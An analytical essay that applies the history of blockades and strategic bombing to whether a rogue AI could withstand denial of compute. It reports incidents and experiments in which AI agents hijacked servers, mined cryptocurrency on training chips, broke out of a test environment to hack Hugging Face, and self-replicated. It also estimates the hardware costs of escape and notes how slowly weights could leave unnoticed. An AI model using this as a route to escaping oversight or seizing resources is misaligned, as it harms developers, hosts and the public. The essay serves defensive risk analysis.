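# Whether a rogue AI has an economy it can reallocate

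## Why blockaded economies hold out, and what the comparison with a rogue AI assumes

Economic warfare is the attempt to weaken an enemy by attacking the economy that arms, feeds and fuels its forces. Navies blockade ports, air forces bomb factories, and in peacetime governments use sanctions for a similar purpose. The results have often disappointed planners. In both world wars, they cut off much of the enemy's supply of some commodity it seemed unable to do without, but its armies fought on because officials and firms moved what remained from less important uses to the war.

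An AI system that has escaped human control needs computers to run on, and the people trying to stop it would presumably begin by taking computers away. It might absorb the loss as a blockaded state does, by dropping its less important activities to keep the important ones going. Or it might live off other people's machines, more like a parasite or an insurgency, and have little of its own to reallocate. Nobody seems to have argued this question at length in print. The historians cited below do not write about AI, so every application of their cases to a rogue AI is an inference.

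A rogue AI here means an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they cannot readily stop. This definition is stipulated because people use the related terms loosely. "Loss of control" now appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers share no workable understanding of the phrase. The "cannot readily stop" part of the definition is close to the top severity level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, where corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the system remain. Policy analysts already use the word "rogue" and the comparison with insurgents. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for example, describes an exercise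 called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior US security officials who had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Compute is computing capacity, above all the specialised chips (accelerators) that run large AI models. A rogue AI might steal it, rent it or hide on it. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. A host is a person, firm, government or machine whose resources the AI uses, with or without the host's knowledge. Examples are a university with a hidden copy on its servers and someone who willingly pays the AI's cloud bill. Input denial means weakening an adversary by cutting off something it needs, as blockades, sanctions, bombing and refusal of service do. Reallocation, one possible response, means moving a scarce input from less valuable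 uses to more valuable ones after a loss of supply.

### Olson's argument about essential goods

The First World War lasted more than four years, though some intelligent people had thought before 1914 that blockade would end a European war within months. The banker Ivan Bloch reckoned in 1899 that in the first year of fighting France would be short of one month's food and Germany two, while England would run out altogether after three months. He concluded that modern war had become impossible to contemplate. In *Economic Warfare*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2023) contrasts this forecast with the war itself, in which fighting power on all sides grew until 1917 or 1918 and civilian living standards fell slowly. The more agrarian continental economies, which Bloch had expected to last longest, gave way fastest.

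The standard explanation comes from Mancur Olson, an American economist later famous for his work on collective action. He gave it in a 1962 article on the Allied bombing of Germany and a 1963 book on British food supplies in three wars. Harrison revisited both in a 2019 column for VoxEU, a site where economists write for a general audience.

Olson held that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", while planners had been asking which goods were essential. He pointed out that almost any good has uses of both types. Wheat, for example, is used for both bread and cake. When a tenth of the wheat disappears, people give up the tenth they value least. For economists, what counts is a good's value at the margin, meaning the value of the last unit used. Olson argued that, at the margin, a dollar's worth of food is worth about as much as a dollar's worth of anything else,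 in both war and peace.

The view Olson attacked can be stated as an input-output model, of the kind associated with the economist Wassily Leontief, which fixes how much of each input a unit of each product requires. If every tank takes a set number of ball bearings, then halving the supply of bearings halves the number of tanks, and an analyst who finds the right input has found a way to cripple the enemy. Olson objected that this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption of fixed proportions. It no longer holds once users can switch to something else, or do without the input where it hardly matters.

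Suppose a state uses 100 units of oil a month. Its army uses 30, its industry 30, and motorists and households 40. A blockade cuts the supply by 40. If every user lost the same share, the army would get only 18. Instead, the government stops all private supplies, so the army and the factories still get 30 each, and an observer who watched only the front would think the blockade had failed. The blockade then cuts another 40, leaving 20 units for an army and industry that need 60. Private use is already at zero, and the loss is more than either the army or industry uses, so both must lose oil. Even if the government shut every factory, the army would be a third short.

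| Use of oil | Before the blockade | After a loss of 40 | After a second loss of 40, army first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Industry | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Private users | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Invented values show how steeply the damage rises. If a unit is worth 1 in private hands, 3 in industry and 5 to the army, the 100 units are worth 280. The first cut takes 40 units from private use and reduces the total value by 40. The second reduces it by 140 (30 units at 3 and 10 units at 5), although the fleet has stopped the same amount of oil as before. If the first cut had reduced every user's supply by the same percentage, the loss would have been 112, so rationing preserves 72 in value for the state.

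The motorists and households stand in for the civilian sector, the part of a state's economy whose consumption a government can cut to protect the war effort. All the protection in the example comes from them. Without them, the state would begin with 60 units for the army and industry alone, and the first cut of 40 would have the same effect as the second cut did before. Two states can lose the same amount of oil to the same fleet and fare quite differently, depending on how much of their oil went to nonessential civilian use beforehand.

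Britain's food supply in the Second World War fits the first half of the example fairly well. Before the war Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories, including more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. According to the VoxEU column, by 1942 food was arriving at half the rate of the war's first nine months. British farmers grew much more, but not enough to close the gap. Calories per person nevertheless stayed roughly constant, the government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, and death rates among children and adult civilians were lower in 1942 than in 1939. Some countries that were almost self-sufficient in food when they entered the war did much worse, either because they were poorer and so had fewer inessential uses to cut, or because their markets were too poorly connected for the right substitutions to happen, or both.

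Olson thought a blockade could still be useful. He expected substitution to save an economy mainly when it was rich and the interruption was only partial, so that enough supply remained for the most important uses. Both conditions are easy to forget because the famous cases meet them.

### Germany under blockade and bombing

Harrison estimates that at least 80 percent of what is supposedly known about economic warfare rests on Germany between 1914 and 1945. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, tried to correct for this with eight case studies, ranging from Anglo-French commerce raiding after 1688 to the sanctions on Rhodesia and South Africa. They report that adaptation softened the effect in every case, but figures are still available only for the German cases.

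In the first winter of the First World War, with the North Sea ports closed, German traders brought goods in through the neutral Netherlands and across the Baltic from Sweden. The Allies responded by pressing neutral governments to import no more than their own people needed, and by blacklisting suspected violators. By 1917 the volume of German imports had fallen to 40 percent of its 1913 level. Meanwhile, Germans found substitutes for many goods. Chemical plants made synthetic nitrates to replace imported natural ones, and textile mills turned from cotton to flax, hemp and wood fibre. Bakers used barley, oats and maize instead of wheat, while vegetable fats replaced butter and ground acorns replaced coffee. Civilian users of fuel, metal goods and textiles did with less, often much less, and found they could give up many uses of goods that everyone had thought essential.

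The best-known test came in 1943. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, and Allied analysts reasoned, correctly, that war production could not do without bearings. American bombers struck on 17 August and again on 14 October. According to the official United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its pre-raid level. If plants elsewhere held steady, Germany had lost about a third of its supply. Yet the investigators, who had the industry's records and questioned war production officials, found no measurable effect on essential war production. Users drew on large stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. A "czar" with unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials began dispersing the industry, and rebuilding went faster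 because machine tools had survived the bombs much better than the factory buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level.

Schweinfurt is weaker evidence of German industry's resilience than its fame suggests. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the October raid and did not return for four months. All the attacks on the town together used about half of one percent of the bombs the Allies dropped in the air war. The case shows that German industry could withstand two heavy raids followed by a long pause, but not what would have happened under a raid every fortnight.

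National totals are even harder to interpret. Between 1942 and 1944 the weight of bombs falling on Germany rose about a hundredfold while munitions output tripled. Output might have grown even faster without the bombing, so the increase doesn't prove that the bombing failed, as sceptics claimed. Harrison recounts how the British Bombing Survey Unit, which carried out Britain's own inquiry, compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely undamaged ones, month by month and industry by industry, from April 1943 to June 1944. This method, now standard and known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the bombing from the gap that opens between the two groups, which excludes whatever raised or lowered output everywhere. Total output rose in both groups, but in the bombed towns it fell 13.7 percent short of the comparison group, while war output fell only 6 percent short. The loss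 also shrank over time, which the British analysts attributed to the Germans getting better at shifting the damage onto civilian industry.

This is about as direct as historical evidence of reallocation gets. War production still fell by six percent, so reallocation reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The estimates may also be too high. If a firm moved an order from a bombed town to a spared one, the comparison would show a loss in the first and a gain in the second, even though the country as a whole had lost nothing. Such moves would inflate the estimates, perhaps more for war goods, because their managers had the most reason to move them. Correcting for this would probably still show that civilian output suffered more, but the exact ratio might change.

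The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the German economy was resilient partly because it was undermobilised for most of the war. Many factories worked a single shift, relatively few women had entered industry, households and shops held plenty of goods, and machinery stood partly idle, so managers could replace wrecked machines with unused ones. In Olson's theory, rich economies can give up low-value uses of their resources. On the Survey's account, Germany in 1943 also had resources it was wasting, which another economy under attack may not have.

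### Where the cushion ran out

Broadberry and Harrison use the term "displacement effect" for what the British analysts had found, that the burden shifted from the war effort to ordinary people. They read Olson as implying a process in several rounds. In the first round, officials and firms easily cover the loss by drawing on stocks and cutting trivial uses. In the second, stocks are lower and the trivial uses are gone, so each further saving is harder. The attacker sees almost no effect for a long time. Then civilians reach a point where they can't or won't give up any more, and the damage reaches the front all at once. That point is hard to predict, partly because it depends on people's willingness to keep making sacrifices as well as on how much they have to eat.

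The blockade was the smaller cause of hunger in Germany in the First World War. Harrison estimates that food for human consumption fell from 90.4 trillion calories in 1913 to 50.6 trillion in 1917. Lost imports account for 10.8 trillion of the drop. The other 28.9 trillion was lost from domestic production, because the army and the war industries had taken men, horses, machinery and nitrates from German farms. (Harrison describes the domestic share as more than three-quarters, but his figures give about 73 percent.) A state at war takes resources from its own civilian sector while the enemy cuts off supplies from abroad. This is why Broadberry and Harrison doubt that economic warfare alone can win a long war. They think Germany could have survived the blockade with relative ease if armies had not been pressing it on several fronts.

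Germany's nitrogen supply in 1944 is a real case much like the oil example. Nitrogen goes into both explosives and fertiliser, and Germany made much of its supply in the same synthetic plants that made its oil. When the Allies bombed those plants for the oil, nitrogen output also fell, from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, farmers had received 54 percent of the supply for the crop year 1943–44, and officials planned to cut them to 25 percent the following year and then to nothing. Explosives production held up while there was still farm nitrogen to divert. But the farms had been getting roughly 40,000 tons a month, which was less than the 55,000 lost, and by the end of 1944 there was almost nothing left to take from them. Factories then began to fill shells with a mixture of explosive and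 rock salt. A few weeks before the surrender, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, sent nitrogen back to the farms at the expense of ammunition, having decided by himself that the war was lost and that the next harvest mattered more.

Civilians used almost no aviation fuel, so there was little to divert to the military. Germany's synthetic plants produced 175,000 tons of it in April 1944, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Oil consumption overtook production in May, but reserves delayed the effect for about six months. Meanwhile, the air force cut pilot training and reduced the running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. By December the army was planning an offensive in the Ardennes on the assumption that it would capture Allied fuel on the way. Olson himself cited synthetic oil as a case where substitution had reached its limit. The plants were already a substitute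 for crude oil that Germany did not have, and there was no further substitute available.

Historians disagree about how hard the Allies pressed this campaign. Harrison writes that repeated bombing might have stopped the Germans from rebuilding, but that the Allies did not undertake it. That is hard to reconcile with the American record of Leuna, the largest plant, which Allied bombers attacked 22 times in a year. Repair crews of several thousand men repeatedly restarted it, sometimes within days, but its output over the period averaged only 9 percent of capacity. German engineers were as inventive at Leuna as at Schweinfurt, and they had another czar with absolute priority and up to 350,000 workers across the industry. But the bombers kept returning to Leuna, and a synthetic oil plant was too large and intricate to disperse through the countryside as the bearing works had been.

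The final collapse came after the Allies turned to bombing railways and canals in September 1944. These attacks eventually took up more than a third of their bombing effort. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 at the start of March 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow. Total output held up fairly well through November, but from December production fell week after week in nearly every industry.

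The evidence that bombing reduced rail traffic is stronger than the evidence that the loss of traffic caused the collapse. British analysts followed 31 railway districts through 1944 and found that traffic declined only in the 23 that the bombers had attacked, which is good evidence that the bombing was responsible. They then argued that war production fell in step with rail shipments, a month or two later. That argument rested on ten monthly observations from a period in which, as Harrison notes, everything was collapsing at once. He also warns that self-interest may have biased both the accounts that Germans gave at the time and the ones that the Allies compiled afterwards. The railway explanation is plausible and probably the best available, but the evidence for it is observational.

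If it is right, it adds something to Olson's argument. After attacks on bearings or aircraft plants, German officials could still reallocate what remained, but attacks on railways took away their means of doing so. At the end of the war, some German firms still held stocks of steel that the American investigators described as ranging from comfortable to generous, while production around them stopped for lack of coal and parts. The economy still had spare resources in places, but nobody could move them to where they were needed.

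The Allies perhaps missed an opportunity by leaving German power stations alone. They did so partly because planners assumed that the Germans could reallocate electricity, using the grid to replace power lost in one region with power from another. American investigators found after the war that this assumption was wrong. The system had been precarious from the start, and secret German minutes recorded fears that the Allies would notice. Destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity. An attacker can evidently overrate an adversary's ability to adapt as well as underrate it, and can only find out by examining what the adversary has and how it is connected.

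### Five things that adaptation needs

Neither Olson nor the historians who followed him listed what a state needs in order to hold out, but Broadberry and Harrison do list the economic responses open to a state under attack. It can draw down stocks, economise and substitute, redirect its trade, and produce at home what it used to import. We can derive five requirements from this list by asking what a state must already have to respond in each of these ways.

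1. The state needs low-value uses to give up. Britain had sugar and butter, Germany had idle machines and, for a while, fertilised fields. A country can also use up this cushion before the war begins. Italy, Germany and Japan had all cut their inessential imports in the 1930s so as to withstand a blockade, and Broadberry and Harrison argue that this made the imports they had left more precious, and the loss of any more of them worse.

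2. Somebody must have the authority to shift resources, and a working way of doing it. In Britain this was rationing; in Germany it was the czars, until the trains stopped. The authority's own priorities decide which way the resources move, as Speer's change of mind about nitrogen shows.

3. Stocks buy time. Reserves of oil kept German forces moving for about six months after production had fallen below consumption, and reserves of bearings helped to cover the gap while the Schweinfurt plants recovered. A stock never cures a permanent loss, but it gives the other four adjustments a chance to work.

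4. Substitutes or home production have to exist, or be within reach. British farmers ploughed up marginal land. South Africa, under sanctions, was wealthy enough to build a synthetic oil industry, and Rhodesia had hydroelectric power. Each of these rested on land, plant or labour that the state already commanded. For an AI the equivalent would be a productive base: power, data centres, chips, repair and labour that the AI itself controls and can direct.

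5. Outside suppliers can replace the ones that the enemy has closed off. Germany had the Dutch and the Swedes, Italy in the 1930s had Germany, and Cuba had the Soviet Union. This is the one requirement that depends on other people's choices, so it is also the one that an attacker can go after by bargaining with third parties or threatening them.

Reallocation in the strict sense depends on the first two, because a state needs both low-value uses to cut and someone able to cut them. The other three support companion adjustments, which postpone a loss or make up for it without anyone having to decide what matters least. In practice all five occur together, and at Schweinfurt they are almost impossible to separate. They are easier to separate when the adversary is not a state.

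States under attack have also defended their shipping, escalated the fighting, or conquered a neighbour to get its oil and grain, and none of the five covers these responses. A rogue AI that broke into new computers after losing old ones would be doing something closer to conquest than to rationing. Making up for a lost host by finding another is called host replacement. In the list, it fits best with outside suppliers, though the supplier may never have agreed to supply anything. It should be kept separate from reallocation, because an AI could be very good at one and incapable of the other.

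The claim under test, that a rogue AI lacks most of the five, has some initial plausibility. A state at war governs a society that existed before the war and consumes a great deal for unrelated reasons, and the government can divert that consumption to the war. A rogue AI has no population whose comforts it could cut, and the machines it runs on belong to its hosts. It also may not be able to shrink gradually, as an army does when fuel is short. It has a minimum operating requirement, the least compute on which one working copy can run. Below that, its only option is dormancy, which means surviving as stored weights without running, using almost no resources. On this view, the AI resembles the state without motorists in the oil example, and the first serious loss of compute would already harm something it cared about.

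This picture could be wrong in several ways. An AI that runs many copies on many tasks may have some tasks it could drop with little loss, and it may direct its copies better than any ministry has directed an economy. It may have money or helpers, or it may find new hosts faster than anyone can close the old ones, in which case the lack of a civilian sector would matter much less than the comparison with a blockade suggests. A single verdict on resilience would combine these separate questions, so from here on the test is the five requirements, each of which a rogue AI can pass or fail separately.

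## What a rogue AI would run on: stolen, rented and hidden computers

A rogue AI would start with no computers of its own, so it would have to steal them, rent them, or get people to buy and keep them for it. The table below shows who else could shut the machines down in each case. Stolen compute has two rows because an AI still running inside its developer's data centre is in a different position from one that has broken into a stranger's server.

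| Source of compute | Owner of the machine | Who pays for power and repair | What the AI can decide | What ends the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines, misused | The developer | The developer | What running copies do with the chips they already have | The developer stops the workload |
| Strangers' machines, hijacked | A person or firm that does not know | The same person or firm | What to run until the owner notices | The owner closes the hole or unplugs the machine |
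| Rented machines | A cloud provider | The provider, out of the rent | How much to rent, where, and for which tasks | An unpaid bill or a closed account |
| Hidden hardware | A helper or front company | The helper, perhaps with the AI's money | Nearly everything except physical work | The helper backs out, police seize the machines, or parts fail |

An AI cannot legally own a server, so even hidden hardware belongs to a person or a company. The AI's control over that hardware would depend on the owner's continued cooperation.

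### How much hardware one copy needs

A model normally has to fit into the memory of the accelerators that run it. The size of its weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Two bytes is common, and engineers can compress this to one byte or half a byte with some loss of quality. The accelerators also need room for the text the model is working on, so the size of the weights is a lower bound on the memory needed.

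*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from the research group Palisade, provides two working examples. Both use open-weight Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. One model had 27 billion parameters and ran on a single Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes, so they fit. The other had 122 billion parameters and ran on two H100s with a total of 160 gigabytes. Its weights would need 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the team must have used a compressed version. Only about 10 billion of those parameters are active at each step, which makes the model faster, but all 122 billion still have to be in memory.

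Some open-weight models are much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes for its weights. Storing the weights alone would take thirteen 80-gigabyte cards. The model also needs working memory, so in practice it would take two servers of eight cards each. Newer cards have more memory, so fewer would be needed.

Rental prices differ between providers and change from month to month, so the costs below assume an illustrative price of $3 an hour for every accelerator. The costs scale in proportion to that price.

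| What runs | Memory for weights | Accelerators | Rent per day at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 1 | $72 |
| One copy, 122 billion parameters | 122 GB or less | 2 | $144 |
| One copy, a trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 16 | $1,152 |
| A fleet | Depends on the model | 1,000 | $72,000 |

On these assumptions, one copy of the 27-billion-parameter model costs about $26,000 a year, roughly what a low-paid worker earns. A thousand accelerators cost $26 million a year and could hold 500 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model or 62 copies of the trillion-parameter one. Each loaded copy can serve many agents at once (an agent is a model set to work on a task with tools), so there could be more agents than copies.

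The minimum operating requirement is therefore low, and it is also somewhat flexible. If the 122-billion-parameter model lost one of its two cards, compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce its weights to 61 gigabytes, which fits on the remaining card. The copy would be slower and probably less able, but it could keep running. So the earlier suggestion that an AI, unlike an army short of fuel, cannot shrink gradually is slightly too strong, since it can shrink by a step or two.

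The requirement also falls over time. Air and colleagues tested whether models could break into a machine and install a working copy of a model there. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters failed in all 25 runs in which it did not refuse. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the one with 122 billion. This is one narrow task, and the leading companies do not generally publish the size of their best models, so outsiders cannot say what a rogue copy of one of those would need.

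### Running on the developer's machines

An AI that misuses its developer's computers already has everything it needs installed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The report was a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents working inside those companies. Two incidents show what such misuse has looked like so far.

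The first involved ROME, a coding agent that a team at Alibaba trained partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The team suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several runs. Engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The agent had diverted accelerators from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance it had connected to an outside machine in a way that can bypass controls on incoming traffic, and its task instructions had included neither action.

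ROME's diversion of chips from training to mining is probably the nearest thing on record to reallocation by an AI, but the training was Alibaba's and the agent gave up nothing of its own. The case is closer to an employee using office equipment for a private business than to a government reallocating its own resources. It is also unclear whether the agent gained anything. The team's account doesn't give the number of chips, the duration or the proceeds, or identify who would have received the coins, and mining provides an income only if the miner can later spend the coins. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but reports no experiment that would distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the agent was reproducing a routine from its training data.

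The second incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Beginning on 8 July, agents running on these models reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

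The agents used outside computers to run scripts, relay traffic and store files, while the models directing them ran in OpenAI's research environment, on compute that OpenAI had assigned to the test. The agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and in a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They stored files and stolen credentials in a user's account at another firm, which OpenAI does not name. By OpenAI's account, the agents did not copy the models' weights anywhere during the intrusion.

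The agents were easy to stop once someone noticed them, because they ran on OpenAI's own accelerators and OpenAI did not need to seize anything or persuade anyone. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the test, and they began shutting it down. In the first hours of 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 software repositories the agents had been using to pass messages. By 23 July, they had reportedly shut down every workload using that family of research models and locked the weights. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more version running with little traffic.

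OpenAI went on supplying the compute for more than three weeks after the first alarm because it had not understood what the agents were doing with it. A monitoring tool raised that alarm, about the same test, on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it, and the responders switched it off. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way through.

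Stolen credentials can serve as a stock, because they can outlast the copies that stole them and cost nothing to keep. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. But stolen credentials are useful only until somebody replaces them, and Hugging Face had already replaced two by the time OpenAI got in touch.

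The account of the shutdown comes mostly from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that includes the attack but not the response. On the evidence available, the agents meet only the first half of the definition of a rogue AI. They acted against the wishes of those responsible for them, but OpenAI could stop them within days of starting to look.

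### Borrowing a stranger's model

An AI outside its developer's systems could install its own weights on a hijacked machine, if the machine has suitable accelerators, or it could send its work to a model that the victim is already running. Criminals have been doing the second for some time. Security researchers call this theft of access to someone else's language model LLMjacking.

In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an attack in which the stolen model does the planning. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and over the summer an attacker's software sent it a complete set of instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the model was instructed to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners,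 for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The targets included other exposed AI services and access keys. Symantec said the design was meant to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next".

This is close to a working plan for running on other people's computers. The victim owns the machine and pays for the processing, either in electricity or in fees to an AI company, so the attacker avoids both the cost and the risk that a provider will ban its account. If one victim cuts off access, the software can send its next request to another. The software needs almost no computing power of its own, because it carries instructions and no model weights.

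People built it and set its aims, though, so it is a criminal tool and not a rogue AI, despite the headline of TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. It is also unclear whether the tool works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* notes that the decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so Symantec captured only a plan. TechRadar describes an active campaign but adds that Symantec gives no number of victims. A short Russian summary, iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, reports that the researchers have no evidence that the tool has been used in real large-scale attacks. The decoy did log more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans and attempts to use stolen keys. These show that many people are looking for free AI services,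 but they are little evidence about this tool.

Sysdig, another security company, has better evidence that someone has used the method. On 12 June 2026 it observed an attacker using exposed model capacity to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. This supply is large but probably of low quality, because people mostly install Ollama to run small models on modest hardware. A server that can handle only a 7-billion-parameter model is of little use to an AI that needs a model a hundred times larger.

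A hijacked service runs the victim's model, so a rogue AI using one would be handing its plans to a different system, which might refuse, misunderstand or do the job badly. The attackers in Symantec's case expected refusals and wrote long passages to prevent them. An AI might accept this if it mainly cared about getting some task done, but to keep itself running it would need somewhere to put its own weights.

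### Installing itself on a stranger's machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether current models can do that. They told a model to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The rates in the table exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Successes | Rate |
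|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The improvement from one Claude model to the other took nine months. Neither was copying its own weights, which Anthropic keeps private, so their scores measure skill at the task rather than the ability to escape. Refusals also matter more than the table shows. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 attempts and succeeded in only 7 percent of all 124.

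In a separate demonstration, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single instruction on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy copied itself to the next until one was running on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

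These conditions favoured the AI. The team had given every target a suitable accelerator and one easily exploited security flaw, installed no defences, and made sure that each copy could find the next machine. Outside the experiment, an AI would first have to find a vulnerable machine with 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and then keep its owner from noticing that an expensive chip was busy. The experiment shows that installation no longer requires a human, but it did not measure how many real machines would be vulnerable.

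Getting into a machine is also easier than making a model run there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports tests of an experimental worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Some copies had to run their own model, while others could rely on one running elsewhere. Even when the researchers supplied full access to the target, copies that had to start a model on the target's accelerator succeeded in 68.8 percent of attempts, against 93.8 percent for the others. Such a worm could infect many computers and still depend on the few that can run the model, so the number of infected machines would overstate its capacity to run the model.

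### Renting machines and hiding them

Rented compute gives the AI more choice than stolen compute does. It can add or drop machines by the hour, pick the country, and choose which tasks to spend money on. If it has anything like a budget to ration, that budget is probably for rented compute. The provider replaces broken parts and pays the electricity bill, but the AI has to keep paying and avoid attracting attention, and the provider can quickly close its account.

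The machines in the Palisade demonstration came from three commercial providers, which shows that ordinary rental offers are good enough for a model of that size. But people opened the rental accounts. An AI would have to open them itself or through somebody else, and whether it could depends partly on how strictly providers check customers' identity. An earlier benchmark, RepliBench, tested resource acquisition as one of several skills needed for self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed ten tries, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of 20 task families. However, the tasks were separate, and the model didn't have to combine them against a provider that was paying attention.

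Mining cryptocurrency on rented chips is unlikely to cover the rent for long, because if it did, the owners could mine on the chips themselves or raise their prices. Mining on stolen computers is profitable because the victim bears the cost, as in the attack that Symantec described. An AI that rents chips would therefore need to earn the rent by selling work, or steal the money. At the assumed price, a small copy would need $72 a day, which it could earn from fairly unskilled online work if customers will buy it. To get $72,000 a day, it would need something closer to a real company, with customers and bank accounts that investigators could trace, or a steady run of large thefts.

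A rogue AI that bought its hardware wouldn't need a rental company, but it would still depend on other people. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 installed (again a round assumption), which is like paying about fourteen months of rent in advance at $3 an hour. Someone has to sign for the delivery, find a building, and replace the parts that fail. Two cards would fit in a machine under a desk and use little more power than an electric heater. A thousand H100s, at up to 700 watts each, would draw up to 700 kilowatts before counting the cooling and the rest of the servers. The electricity is cheap compared with the hardware, about $1,700 a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But a supply that size needs an industrial connection, which a utility has to approve and an investigator can look up.

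It is therefore plausible that a rogue AI could run on small hidden machines, but a large hidden fleet is much less plausible unless it passes for a legitimate business. None of the incidents described above involved hardware that an AI had arranged for people to buy and conceal. Such hardware would come closer than stolen or rented computers to giving the AI a productive base, but the AI would still depend on human helpers to do what its programs cannot, such as replacing a failed power supply.

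### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports often call all of these incidents escapes, but Oliver Sourbut, a writer on AI safety, distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. Breaking in can be taken to mean getting into somebody else's systems, and breaking out to mean getting past the limits of the environment in which people have placed an AI. Full escape would mean that a copy of the AI runs on machines where the people responsible for it cannot switch it off.

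OpenAI's agents did the first two in July 2026. ROME's outside connection was at least an attempt at the first. The copies in the Palisade experiment came closest to the third technically, since they ran on separate machines with their own weights and no longer needed the original. But the researchers controlled every machine and had asked for the copying. As of late October 2026, there was no public record of an AI that had, without being instructed to, taken its own weights out of its developer's control and kept running elsewhere while people tried to stop it.

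Part of the reason may be that no system has seriously tried. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and had no evident reason to run on another computer. Air and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves when they faced replacement or other pressure, but the researchers had set up those situations to see what the models would do.

The weights would be easier to copy out than their size suggests. One of the files that OpenAI's agents took was 731 megabytes, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would be nearly 1,400 times as large. But sending them evenly over twenty days would take only about 5 megabits per second, less than many home connections can manage. The transfer would stand out only to someone monitoring how much data left the building. The agents would also have needed access to the weights, and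 the fact that they reached other parts of OpenAI's systems does not show that they could have got it.

An open-weight model has no such problem, because its weights are public. In a minority of the Palisade runs, the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, though nobody had suggested this. A rogue AI built on such a model could lie dormant at no cost and practically forever, since thousands of people may keep the file for their own reasons. Defenders could not realistically remove every copy, so input denial would have to target accelerators alone.

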